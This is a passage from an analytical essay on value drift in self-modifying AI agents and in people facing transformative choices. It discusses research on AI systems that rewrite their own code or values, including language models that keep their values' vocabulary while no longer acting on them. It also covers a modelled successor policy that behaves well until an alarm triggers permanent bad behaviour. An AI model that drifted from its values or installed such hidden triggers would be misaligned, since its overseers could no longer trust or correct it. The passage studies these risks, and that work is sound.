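The 64 per cent figure also includes shifts that a later edit reverses. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports 100 trials in which an AI system rewrote itself to do better on a set of mathematics problems. Its performance dropped at some point in 92 of the trials, but only 14 ended with worse performance than at the start, partly because the system could measure its score and so could go back to an earlier version. An agent that hasn't noticed a shift in its values has no similar reason to go back.

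If each of 50 edits has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance of any mistake is at most 50 × 0.1 = 5 per cent, whether or not the mistakes are independent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to an unlimited series of edits. One of its schedules allows the kth test an error probability of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. This gives 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth.

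One test of the method used a program that adjusts its own settings for solving numerical problems, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. When the program checked each change on only eight sampled tasks, 76.5 per cent of the runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. With the full method none did, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent. The full method also raised the share of tasks solved at the end from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it needed almost nine times as many comparisons. When the problems required more accurate answers, the eight-task check made no mistakes and the extra testing gained nothing.

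Small differences take a lot of data to confirm. About 240,000 paired comparisons are enough to confirm a gain of one percentage point with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, according to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test. Confirming a gain a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. Such an agent can accumulate guaranteed gains even if its successive edits depend on one another, but it needs fresh reference data after each adopted edit and more testing as the remaining gains shrink. Both methods protect only the score that the tester has chosen to measure, so they cannot distinguish old values from new ones that produce the same score, however many samples are taken.

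### Precise tools and imprecise knowledge

The testing problem is how to find out what an edit did. Suber considers the earlier problem of knowing which edit to make. He argues that people will be able to make precise changes to a mind long before they know which changes to make, because it is easier to manipulate the parts of a brain than to understand how they work together. Intelligent machines should reach this stage before human beings do.

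A machine can have access to its own code without understanding it. People already struggle to follow programs much simpler than a mind, and Suber sees no reason why a machine's mind should be simpler than a human one. He considers trial and error on one's own code about as dangerous as trial and error in brain surgery, because a bad edit could remove the abilities the machine would need to recognize and undo the damage. He expects self-modification to become less risky, and perhaps more frequent, once understanding of the code catches up with the ability to edit it.

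The obvious objection is that no one could have the tools to change their preferences precisely without also being able to foresee the results. Preferences are very complicated, so anyone who could produce exactly the preference they wanted would have to understand how preferences arise and what they lead to. And hardly anyone would agree to change a preference before they were confident of the result.

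The objection uses "precise" in a different sense from Suber. Someone who knows no Hungarian can replace any letter in a Hungarian novel with any other, without knowing what the change does to the story. A machine that can rewrite its code has this sort of precision. The objection is right that reliably producing a chosen preference takes understanding, but Suber's machine cannot yet do that. His argument would fail only if people or machines had to understand a whole mind before they could alter any part of it, and drugs and brain surgery already show that people don't have to.

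Existing machines also do not always wait until they are confident before changing themselves. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes experiments in which language models revised themselves over many rounds. The models adopted changes after a single test conversation, and none accounted for the possibility that a conversation had gone well by chance. As a result, a model could be confident that it had improved when its behaviour had not detectably changed or had become worse. The models kept using the vocabulary of their original values throughout, but a model can do this even after it stops acting on those values.

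In other experiments, the written values changed too. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares coding agents that had to keep a fixed statement of values with agents that could revise theirs as they worked. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements grew longer and more specific to the task. Among the agents that could revise their values, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores across six starting conditions was a third as wide as among the agents with fixed values. This is modest evidence, with ten runs per condition, but it suggests that an agent's original values are harder to infer from its scores once it can rewrite them.

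### Four kinds of imperfection

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) distinguishes ignorance from imperfect choice and finds that, in its model, only imperfect choice makes matters worse over time. The arguments above, by contrast, make it look as if more ignorance leads to more drift.

They adopt the version of Everitt and colleagues' model in which the agent chooses its next policy at each step, with utility again between 0 and 1 per step and discounted by the factor γ. Tětek and colleagues then let the agent fall short of perfection in four ways:

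- An agent that chooses imperfectly may take an action whose expected value is lower than the best available by up to ε.
- An agent with the wrong utility function misjudges the utility of a step by up to ε.
- An agent with wrong beliefs misjudges the probability of what it will observe next by up to ε.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*.

The damage at step t is how much of the value still available the agent may fail to obtain from then on. This value is measured as of step t, without discounting it back to the start. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the agent can lose at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

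| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | Result for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.5 at step 501, 100 from step 918 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 99.5 at every step |
| Impatience | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | About 42 at every step, if γ is 0.98 and γ* is 0.99 |

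The loss from imperfect choice doubles about every 69 steps because the agent gives so little weight to the distant future. At step 1, everything that will happen after step 917 is worth slightly less than 0.01 in total. An agent with a permitted error of 0.01 may therefore choose successors that will lose all of that value. Tětek and colleagues construct such a case with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each policy installs the next, and the first 917 policies choose the good action while all the later ones choose the bad action.

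This agent behaves perfectly for 917 steps and then never does anything right again. Before the collapse, the loss grows because the collapse is getting closer, even though the agent's behavior has not changed. The formula also allows a gradual decline but does not imply one. Improving the agent's judgment delays the worst case surprisingly little. Making its permitted error a hundred times smaller would delay the loss from reaching 100 by only about 460 steps.

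The formula for imperfect choice gives an average over what the agent might observe, so an unlucky agent can do much worse. Suppose the first observation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an alarm, and the agent installs a successor that behaves well unless it sees the alarm. If the alarm occurs, the successor chooses the bad action forever and loses 99. The expected loss is only 0.0099, which is within the permitted error.

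The other three losses do not depend on t. An agent with the wrong utility function might value two actions at 0.99 when one is worth 1 and the other 0.98. It may then pick the worse action every time, so it loses 0.02 per step and 2 in total. If the errors are random, with each estimate equally likely to be 0.01 too high or too low, the agent still loses about 0.5 in total in a similar example.

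Wrong beliefs do far more damage, because one mistake about the world can have permanent consequences. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step until something goes wrong and nothing after that. A safe action never goes wrong and a risky one goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, but the agent believes each has a 1 per cent risk. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about 66 of the possible 100. The 99.5 in the table is an upper limit, and Tětek and colleagues prove only that the true worst case is at least half the value their formula gives. They calculate a loss of about 11 in a similar example with random errors in belief.

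An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.98 gives half its total weight to roughly the first 34 steps. It therefore values a plan that yields 1 per step for those 34 steps and nothing later about as much as a plan that yields nothing for those steps and 1 per step ever after. Under the correct factor of 0.99, the early plan is worth about 29 and the late one about 71, so the agent can lose about 42 by choosing the early plan.

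### Why ignorance does not compound in this model

An agent that chooses perfectly but has wrong beliefs picks the best successor according to those beliefs. The theorem about perfect agents still applies if we substitute the agent's beliefs for the truth, so each later policy does as well, judged by those beliefs, as the first policy would have done. The agent makes the same sort of mistake at step 900 as at step 1, but it never has a reason to install a successor that it expects to do worse.

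The loss also has a limit at every step. If the agent misjudges the value of each policy by at most 1 unit, it can overrate the policy it picks by 1 and underrate the best policy by 1, so it loses at most 2. An agent with all four imperfections can lose up to the sum of the four separate amounts, but no more than the overall maximum. Even a small error of choice weakens the guarantee over time.

In this model, an agent with wrong beliefs may already stand to lose nearly everything at the first step, while an agent that chooses imperfectly stands to lose only 0.01. But only the loss from imperfect choice compounds, which seriously qualifies the claim that limited information by itself causes values to drift.

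However, the model leaves out the kind of ignorance that concerns Suber. The agent's beliefs are about what it will observe in the world. It never has to guess how an edit will change it, because it picks its next policy by name and gets exactly that policy. Suppose instead that the agent edits its code hoping to become considerate, but becomes violent. By its own values, it has picked a worse successor than it could have had. Under the model, this counts as an error of choice, even though the agent made it through lack of knowledge. The two results are therefore compatible, since ignorance of one's own workings can cause drift even if ignorance of the world need not.

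The model also does not distinguish a successor with new terminal values from one that has the old values but acts on them badly. Tětek and colleagues use lost value as a proxy for misalignment, meaning the extent to which an agent no longer serves the original aims. Only the successor with new values has drifted in the sense used here, but the loss to the original aims could be the same in both cases.

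### How much depends on the assumptions

Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case. They give the agent unlimited power to modify itself, allow any error up to ε, and assume that nobody outside can correct it. Their results therefore do not imply that ordinary agents collapse after 900 steps. The worst case matters most to someone who wants a guarantee before giving a powerful system control over anything important.

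The results for imperfect choice also depend on discounting. Judged from step 1, the self-modifying agent never loses more than 0.01, however badly its successors behave. Their behavior is a problem only if the designer cares more about the distant future than the discount factor implies, and adopted discounting just to make the calculations manageable. A more patient agent takes longer to reach the worst case. If γ is 0.999 and ε is still 0.01, total loss takes about 11,500 steps instead of 917.

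The growth disappears when there is no discounting and the number of steps is fixed. If an agent's expected loss over the whole run is at most 0.01, its expected loss over the second half is also at most 0.01. But this standard is much stricter, since an error in the last step counts as much as one in the first. Tětek and colleagues propose studying the undiscounted case in future work.

The comparison with agents that cannot modify themselves depends on an extra assumption. Tětek and colleagues assume that such an agent errs by at most ε in every situation it meets, which keeps its loss from imperfect choice at 0.01. But a fixed policy can depend on the date. "Choose the good action for 917 steps and the bad one afterwards" is a single policy that never modifies itself, and at step 1 it too is within 0.01 of the best. A small error at the start therefore doesn't protect either agent from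 later losses. The fixed agent is protected only by the assumption that its error stays small.

An agent that knew it made mistakes might be more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this question open, but point out that its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a different model, in which alignment decays because of what people cannot check. It treats alignment as a number τ between 0 and 1. If T is the effort people put into checking and d is the pressure towards drift, τ changes at the rate T − τ(T + d). With three times as much checking as pressure, alignment settles at 3/(3 + 1) = 75 per cent. If checking stops, alignment falls exponentially towards zero. The pressure d grows with the gap between what AI agents can carry out and what people can practically verify, so in this model people's limited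 information about the agents leads directly to drift. However, the equation assumes that drift occurs, whereas Tětek and colleagues derive it from the agent's choices, so their result is more informative about whether ignorance is enough to cause drift.

Their model assumes, however, that the error in the agent's beliefs never exceeds ε and that its edits cannot change those beliefs. A real agent might also rewrite the way it learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this possibility using the theory of how much data a learner needs. The amount depends on the learner's capacity, roughly the variety of patterns it can fit. A learner with too much capacity for its data can fit them in many ways that give different predictions for new cases, like the functions that all passed the paperclip test. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent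 is still guaranteed to learn from a finite amount of data if and only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of every version it could become. Without such a limit, an agent could make a series of changes that each look worthwhile by its own utility function and end up unable to learn something it could have learned before.

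## Choosing when the choice will change the values that judge it

The models of self-modifying agents discussed so far give the agent a utility for every outcome, even if the utility is wrong. A person deciding whether to have a first child may have no such utility. She does not know what being a parent is like, and once she is one she may care about different things. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can rationally make a decision like this by imagining each possible future and picking the one they would like best, which is how most people try to make it.

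### The vampire case

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) describes a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. A vampire gains immortality, great strength and new senses, but has to drink blood and avoid sunlight. Modern vampires drink only animal blood, so the decision doesn't involve murder. All your friends have already accepted the offer and urge you to do the same. They say their lives have a meaning they never had before, which a mere human could not understand.

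If you are deciding whether to become a vampire, advice from friends who have already become vampires is hard to use. It doesn't tell you what being a vampire is like, and the friends who praise the life now have the preferences of vampires.

The bite would change you in two ways. An experience transforms someone epistemically if they learn from it what something is like and could not have learned this any other way. Paul's everyday example is the durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people adore and others find repulsive. You can't learn from a description which group you belong to. She also uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black and white room reading everything there is to know about colour. When Mary first sees a red fire engine, she learns what red looks like.

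An experience transforms someone personally if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. A first taste of durian teaches a person something new but rarely changes them in this way. Someone who joins the police may gradually come to value conformity without learning much that they could not have found out beforehand. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both changes a person in this way and teaches them something they could not have learned without it. Her examples include becoming a vampire, having a first child and, for a person born deaf, gaining hearing through a cochlear implant.

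### Where the calculation stops

The woman who hoped to win a trip to Florida knew roughly what a week of sunshine was worth to her, so she could calculate the trip's expected utility by weighting the value of each kind of weather by its probability.

Suppose a traveller in Thailand can have pineapple for breakfast, which she values at 6, or durian, which she has never tried. There is a 90 per cent chance that the durian is ripe, and an unripe one would be worth −1. The expected utility of the durian is 0.9u + 0.1 × (−1), where u is the utility of tasting ripe durian. She knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but according to Paul, u is in a sense undefined for her, so she cannot calculate the expected utility. Under a more cautious rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, she would order pineapple, because an unripe durian is worse than pineapple. But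 if the durian were certain to be ripe, she would need to know u to apply this rule too.

Personal transformation causes trouble at the same step for a different reason. The outcome may have one utility for the person who decides and another for the person who lives with the decision, but the formula takes only one. The notes to an interview with Paul on tim.blog (2025) use the term "act-state independence" for the assumption that choosing does not change the chooser's preferences. (Decision theorists more often use the term for the assumption that choosing does not change how likely the states of the world are.) Even a chooser who knew exactly what each later self would want would still have to decide whose utility to use.

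The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds a difficulty for people who choose out of self-interest. If the change is drastic enough, the chooser may not regard the later person as herself. Pascal's wager, for example, recommends trying to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The entry cites the philosopher Chan's argument that if faith would turn the non-believer into someone else, that other person would receive the reward.

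### Choosing to find out

Paul recommends deciding whether to have a transformative experience by asking whether one wants to discover who one will become. Someone considering parenthood would ask whether they want to find out who they would become as a parent, rather than whether they would enjoy it. They can answer the first question with their current preferences.

This replaces the missing number with one the chooser can supply. If the traveller values learning what durian tastes like at 7, whatever it turns out to taste like, she should order it. That is sensible at breakfast, where a mistake spoils one meal. It is less convincing for the vampire, who makes the discovery once and must live with it forever. The value of finding out would have to outweigh a whole life that the chooser cannot evaluate.

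People can also discover who they would become by making changes that nobody should make. Gandhi would find this out if he took a pill that made him want to kill people, but he refuses it because he already knows enough about the person he would become. Paul's proposal therefore works best for someone who has ruled out the options they have good reason to reject and still can't decide among the rest.

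Many of her critics deny that the chooser is so ignorant. Elizabeth Harman, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Sharadin observes that new parents typically lack sleep and money, and that philosophy graduate students are familiar with both problems. Paul replies to Harman that someone who helped raise a sibling may already have had the transformative experience, in which case having a child would not be transformative for them. This reply protects Paul's theory but makes it harder to apply, because people would need to know before deciding whether their earlier experience was similar enough to the new one, which is hard to judge without having had both.

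Amy Kind argues that the ignorance is a matter of degree. Someone who can imagine babysitting for an evening can build on that to imagine parenthood, and people with better imaginations will get further. Her argument is weaker for the cochlear implant, since a person who has never heard anything has little to build on.

Other critics accept that the chooser cannot know what the outcome will be like, but deny that this matters. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. McKinnon makes a related point about gender transition. If a person's present life is bad enough, knowing how bad it is can be a sufficient reason to change it, even if they cannot imagine the life that will follow.

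Paul replies that a person who looks into the box because of other people's reports is not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. She also thinks that choosing authentically requires people to assign the values themselves. Her opponents can accept both points and still call the choice rational, so the dispute is largely about whether a rational choice of one's own future has to be authentic in her sense. Paul concedes that people can decide from impersonal facts about how others have fared, but finds this an unsatisfying way to settle something so personal. Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, imagines an argument with a vampire, mainly about how far such facts should guide the decision.

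The data can also mislead. Sarah Moss gives the example of a woman who hears that half of all people who go through childbirth describe it as miraculous. If she intends to decline an epidural, and only 10 per cent of those who decline one describe it that way, the 50 per cent figure does not apply to her. Moss argues that a person who can't rule out belonging to an exceptional group like this does not know the probability for her own case. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to almost any use of statistics. People still choose doctors and buy insurance, and an estimate can be worth acting on even if it isn't knowledge.

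### A person as a group of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, aware that his values might change if he did. He treated the decision as a problem of collective choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) writes that people face the same problem whenever their values may change in a way that bears on the decision.

In one of his examples, Aneri has two job offers, one as a police officer and one as a conservation officer. She values self-direction a little less than conformity. The conservation job allows some self-direction and the police job very little, so by her present values she would find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her very slightly better than conservation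 work suits her now.

Pettigrew's solution is to give each self a utility function and a weight, and to add up the weighted utilities. With two selves, if the later self has weight w and the present self has weight 1 − w, an outcome is worth (1 − w) × (its utility for the present self) + w × (its utility for the later self).

Suppose Aneri now values the conservation job at 7 and the police job at 3. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same, so the job is worth 7 to both selves and 7 overall. If she joins the police, her later self will value that job at 8. If w is the weight given to her later self's values, the police job is worth 3(1 − w) + 8w overall, or 3 + 5w.

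| Weight of the later self | Police job | Conservation job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | Conservation |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 | Conservation |
| 0.8 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 7 | Police |

The decision flips at a weight of 0.8, although nothing about the jobs or either self has changed. If there is only a 90 per cent chance that the police job will change her values, its expected utility for her later self falls to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, and the threshold rises to about 0.89. At a weight of 0.85, she would therefore choose the police job if the change were certain, but the conservation job if it were 90 per cent likely.

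Omohundro's agent, which refuses to change its values, behaves like an Aneri who sets w at 0. Pettigrew also gives weight to the later self's values, so his method can favour changes that Omohundro's agent would refuse. Suppose that refusing the murder pill is worth 10 to both of Gandhi's possible selves, while taking it is worth −90 to the present one and 20 to the murderous one. If the murderous self has a weight above 0.91, taking the pill has the higher weighted sum. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to limit the weights or forbid some options on moral grounds before calculating the sum.

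### What could justify the weights

Before choosing weights, Aneri has to put the two selves' utilities on the same scale. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so doubling every number for her later self would represent that self's preferences equally well. But the police job would then count as 16 for that self, and with equal weights it would be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 16 = 9.5, which beats the conservation job. Pettigrew tries to fix the scale by finding differences in value that are the same size for both selves. If both of Aneri's selves cared equally about avoiding a particular headache, the value of avoiding it could serve as a common unit. Whether such comparisons work is an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as one reason to think they are difficult.

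In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his view, Pettigrew defends giving weight to past and future selves by analogy with duties to other people. The present self holds power over a group it belongs to, and will eventually hand that power to the next self. It owes its future selves some weight because its decisions affect them, though it may give itself a bit more. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. In an example from his book, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in it. On the same day, she receives an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics. If she practised for years to get this chance, her earlier self has some claim on her, but few people would think it strong enough to make her join the band.

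Pettigrew accepts that these duties leave the exact weights open. They rule out ignoring a future self altogether, but Aneri may choose her own weights within a wide range, so in the example above she may take either job. This is a modest result for a theory of rational choice, but it may be the right one, since two sensible people with Aneri's values could surely decide differently.

Paul objected in 2022 that the analogy treats a person's future selves as strangers whose interests she has to balance, when the difficulty is how to see one of them as herself. The objection has some force, because people do not usually think of saving for retirement as giving money to someone else. But Pettigrew needs the analogy only to explain why a later self's values should count. Briggs offers an alternative that does not use the analogy. It gives preferences that a person actually has at some time in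 her life priority over those she would have had only in other circumstances, but it does not favour her present preferences.

Parfit suggested that a person could reasonably care less about their future self when memory, character and intention connect the two less closely. Weighting a future self's preferences by this connection would give very little weight to those of Gandhi's murderous self. It would also give little weight to those of the parent someone is about to become, if parenthood changes people as much as Paul thinks.

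The right weights may depend on what the preference is about. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme to receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He loves roller coasters now but probably won't then. It would be strange for him to buy the trip, because he wants to ride roller coasters only while he enjoys them. Fernando can bind himself to give 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. He now wants the charities to benefit whether or not he still cares about them then, so his later indifference gives him no reason to drop the plan now.

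### The Russian nobleman

Fernando's case is derived from one Parfit published in 1984. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He thinks wealth and age may destroy his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, the middle-aged man asks her to revoke the document.

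If the young man was right that he would no longer exist, the older man cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to someone else. If he was wrong, the older man is a competent adult who has changed his mind about his own property. Parfit's description is consistent with either view, and her husband would have reason to favour whichever one suited him.

Suber's argument against giving a younger self a veto seems to support the older man. But the young man predicted both the change of mind and its cause. Owning an estate gives a person a motive to stop believing that he should give it away, whether or not that belief is mistaken. If the older man had spent twenty years watching land reforms fail and leave peasants hungry, his request would deserve more consideration than if self-interest alone had changed his mind. His wife therefore needs to know why he changed it.

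When weights are applied, the husband's two selves count for less than their disagreement suggests. Most of the decision's effects fall on the peasants, and either self's contentment is not much evidence of what the peasants should have.

### Whether later contentment justifies the change

The vampires are happy that they became vampires, and the older nobleman may be at peace with his views. Suber objected to retroactive consent because a change can produce the approval that seems to excuse it. Pettigrew discusses the same problem in a later paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A nudge passes a common test of legitimacy if the people it steered judge it legitimate. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

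*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if it were better informed. One participant imagines humans taking dogs that want to lead the pack and gorge on raw meat, and redesigning them to be immortal, cleverer and free of any urge to dominate one another. The participant thinks the new dogs probably would not complain. Another replies that "would not complain about after the fact" is different from "would willingly choose".

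Choosing a change and being content with it afterwards can each occur without the other. The redesigned dogs do not complain, but their earlier selves never chose the change and might have fought it. Someone who willingly takes a demanding job may complain about it for years. Another participant points out that a person can be glad to have done something and still not want to do it again, as with a film worth seeing once. A report of contentment is evidence only of how the later self feels about the result.

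In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences like the fox's adaptive, meaning that a person stops wanting what is out of reach, without intending to and usually without noticing. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a Stoic might. Elster thought that satisfying adaptive preferences was poor evidence that a social arrangement served people well, because instead of meeting their original wants, it could satisfy them just as well by shrinking their options until they wanted less.

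One way to tell adaptation from learning is to see whether a preference reverses when the options change back. Suppose a woman raised in the countryside prefers it, moves to a city and comes to prefer that, then moves home and prefers the countryside again. Her preferences seem to follow her circumstances. If she still prefers the city after trying both, she has probably learned something. The test for Aneri would be to offer her the conservation job again after five years in the police.

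The test has limits. If Aneri turns the offer down, she may have learned that she likes police work, or her new habits may have become too strong to break. Nobody can run the test on the vampires, who say they would never go back but do not have the choice. An adaptive preference is also still a preference. A person who loses the use of her legs and comes to enjoy a different life is not deceiving herself merely because she adapted, and an outsider who discounts her contentment may be wrong about what her life is like.

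Elizabeth Harman (2009) examined arguments of the form "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it" and showed that they can fail even when the gladness is entirely reasonable and doesn't result from manipulation. In Pettigrew's version of her example, Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone, and she will have a different child without that risk. She should wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has, will not wish for another in its place, and will be glad she didn't wait.

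Harman argues that Deborah's later preference is reasonable because she loves the particular child she has, and it can be reasonable to prefer what one loves to something better. She does not yet have that love when she decides, so it is not evidence that conceiving now is the better choice. She would also be glad if she waited, because she would then love the other child, so her expected gladness does not favor either option.

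In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until the book disappoints her, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will regret not writing a book that would have met them. A rule against doing anything she will regret can't guide her, because she will regret either choice.

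Being glad afterward is better evidence that a choice was good when the later self has learned something relevant and the change did not create the attachment. A man who dreads a party but knows he enjoyed the last ten can reasonably go because he will be glad he did. His values stay the same, and his later self knows more about how the evening went.

### How well people foresee changes in their values

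Aneri can give weight to her later self's values only if she realizes that her values may change. If she thought the chance of change was 10 per cent instead of 90, she would value the police job for her later self at 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, and she would not take it whatever weights she chose.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports six studies of how much people expect to change, one of which concerned values. The researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme and asked them to rate the importance of ten values, such as hedonism, success and security. Some participants also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others gave those they expected to give ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds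 predicted less change over the next decade than 40-year-olds remembered over the previous one. The gap was smaller among older participants but remained in those over 50.

Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only recently become who they would always be. In another study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years before.

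Comparing memories with predictions does not show which is wrong. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that people might exaggerate how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers had a partial answer, because they had compared their results with a survey that measured 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where a higher figure means less change, the survey gave 0.52, the participants' memories 0.51 and their predictions 0.65. This suggests that the predictions were wrong, although the survey used a different personality test. The researchers had no such check for values. Jarrett also doubted the concert comparison, because people know how their old favourites turned out and may have seen them many times already.

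Berreby reports on Big Think that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection. People may be sure that they will change without knowing how. Suppose that each of five tastes has an independent 30 per cent chance of changing. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so an accurate forecaster will predict no changes. Yet the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. The same problem affects ratings of values. If security is equally likely to become two points more or two points less important to someone, the best single prediction is no change, which will be off by two points either way.

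To address this worry, the researchers simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". Again, people reported more change than they predicted. That result is harder to explain away, but it also depends on memory, and the question was not specifically about values.

A rival explanation is that people know how personality normally develops. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) found that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but did not expect either trait to change further. This roughly matches how these traits develop on average, so some of the gap between perceived past change and expected future change may come from accurate beliefs about ageing.

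Later researchers compared the same people's predictions with their outcomes, though for life satisfaction rather than values. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that Americans underestimated how much their satisfaction would change, in either direction, over about ten years. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirmed the gap in a subsample of the same survey, where people predicted an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and experienced 0.97. But only 36 per cent of individuals had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. Younger and middle-aged people tended to expect too much improvement. Both papers' figures are correct, and the average gap is small. Ellenberg's point also applies here, because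 someone who sees an equal chance of rising or falling a point will predict no change and count as having expected too little.

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that people underestimate some kinds of change. A representative sample of 887 Americans rated the main personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly all the other characteristics on a list. But in data on almost 167,000 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. The Americans were judging people in general, however, not their own futures.

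Many people probably underestimate how much they will change, but the evidence is weaker for values than the original headline suggests. A person in Aneri's position would do better to find out how new police officers' values have changed than to rely on her own forecast. Paul thinks this kind of impersonal evidence leaves out something essential, and Moss warns that it may come from the wrong group.

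### A patient who knew both conditions

Doctors sometimes treat advanced Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received such a device three years earlier. It relieved his symptoms, but he had become manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. His behaviour was chaotic, he had delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and his doctors judged him mentally incompetent. When they adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the room for adjustment shrank as the disease progressed.

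The man had to choose between being lucid but severely disabled without stimulation and being able to move but manic with it. His doctors asked him while he was lucid. He chose the stimulation and went to live in a psychiatric hospital.

*Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review from 2024, lists mania among the most common psychiatric disorders that follow stimulation of this part of the brain. The Dutch case is unusual because the patient had lived in both conditions and could move between them, unlike Paul's human, who has never been a vampire. He also consented beforehand, while competent, so the decision does not rest on his contentment while manic. The decision meets the standard of willing choice better than almost any other example in this debate, even though it led to a condition in which he could no longer make competent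 decisions.

It is harder to say whether he was choosing new values. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt authentic under stimulation and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls this speculative because it is her interpretation of the case and not based on anything the patient said. He may equally have disliked what mania did to him and accepted it so that he could move.

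## A series of small changes, each approved by the one before

The choices discussed so far were single decisions about a bite, a job offer and an implant. Values more often change over a long series of small decisions, and whoever makes the later ones has the values that the earlier ones produced. The series can end with someone the first self would have refused to become, even though each self along the way approved of the next.

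### Why approval does not carry along

A first self can approve of a second, and the second of a third, while the first rejects the third, without any of them contradicting themselves. Approval of a successor is like living next door in this respect, since Anna's neighbour's neighbour may not live next door to Anna. Other relations do carry over from one step to the next. If Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carla, then Anna is older than Carla.

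In a simple model, one number represents a person's values, such as how reluctant they are to kill, and the first self is at 100. Each self accepts any successor within 5 points of its own number and refuses all others. The self at 100 accepts a successor at 95, who accepts one at 90, and after 20 steps the number reaches 0. The self at 100 would have refused every successor after the one at 95.

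More cautious selves can still drift from 100 to 0, but they take longer. If each accepts a change of only 1 point, the drift takes 100 steps instead of 20. It stops before 0 only if the selves' tolerance for change shrinks fast enough. If the accepted change halves every time, the total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 points, so no self drops below 90.

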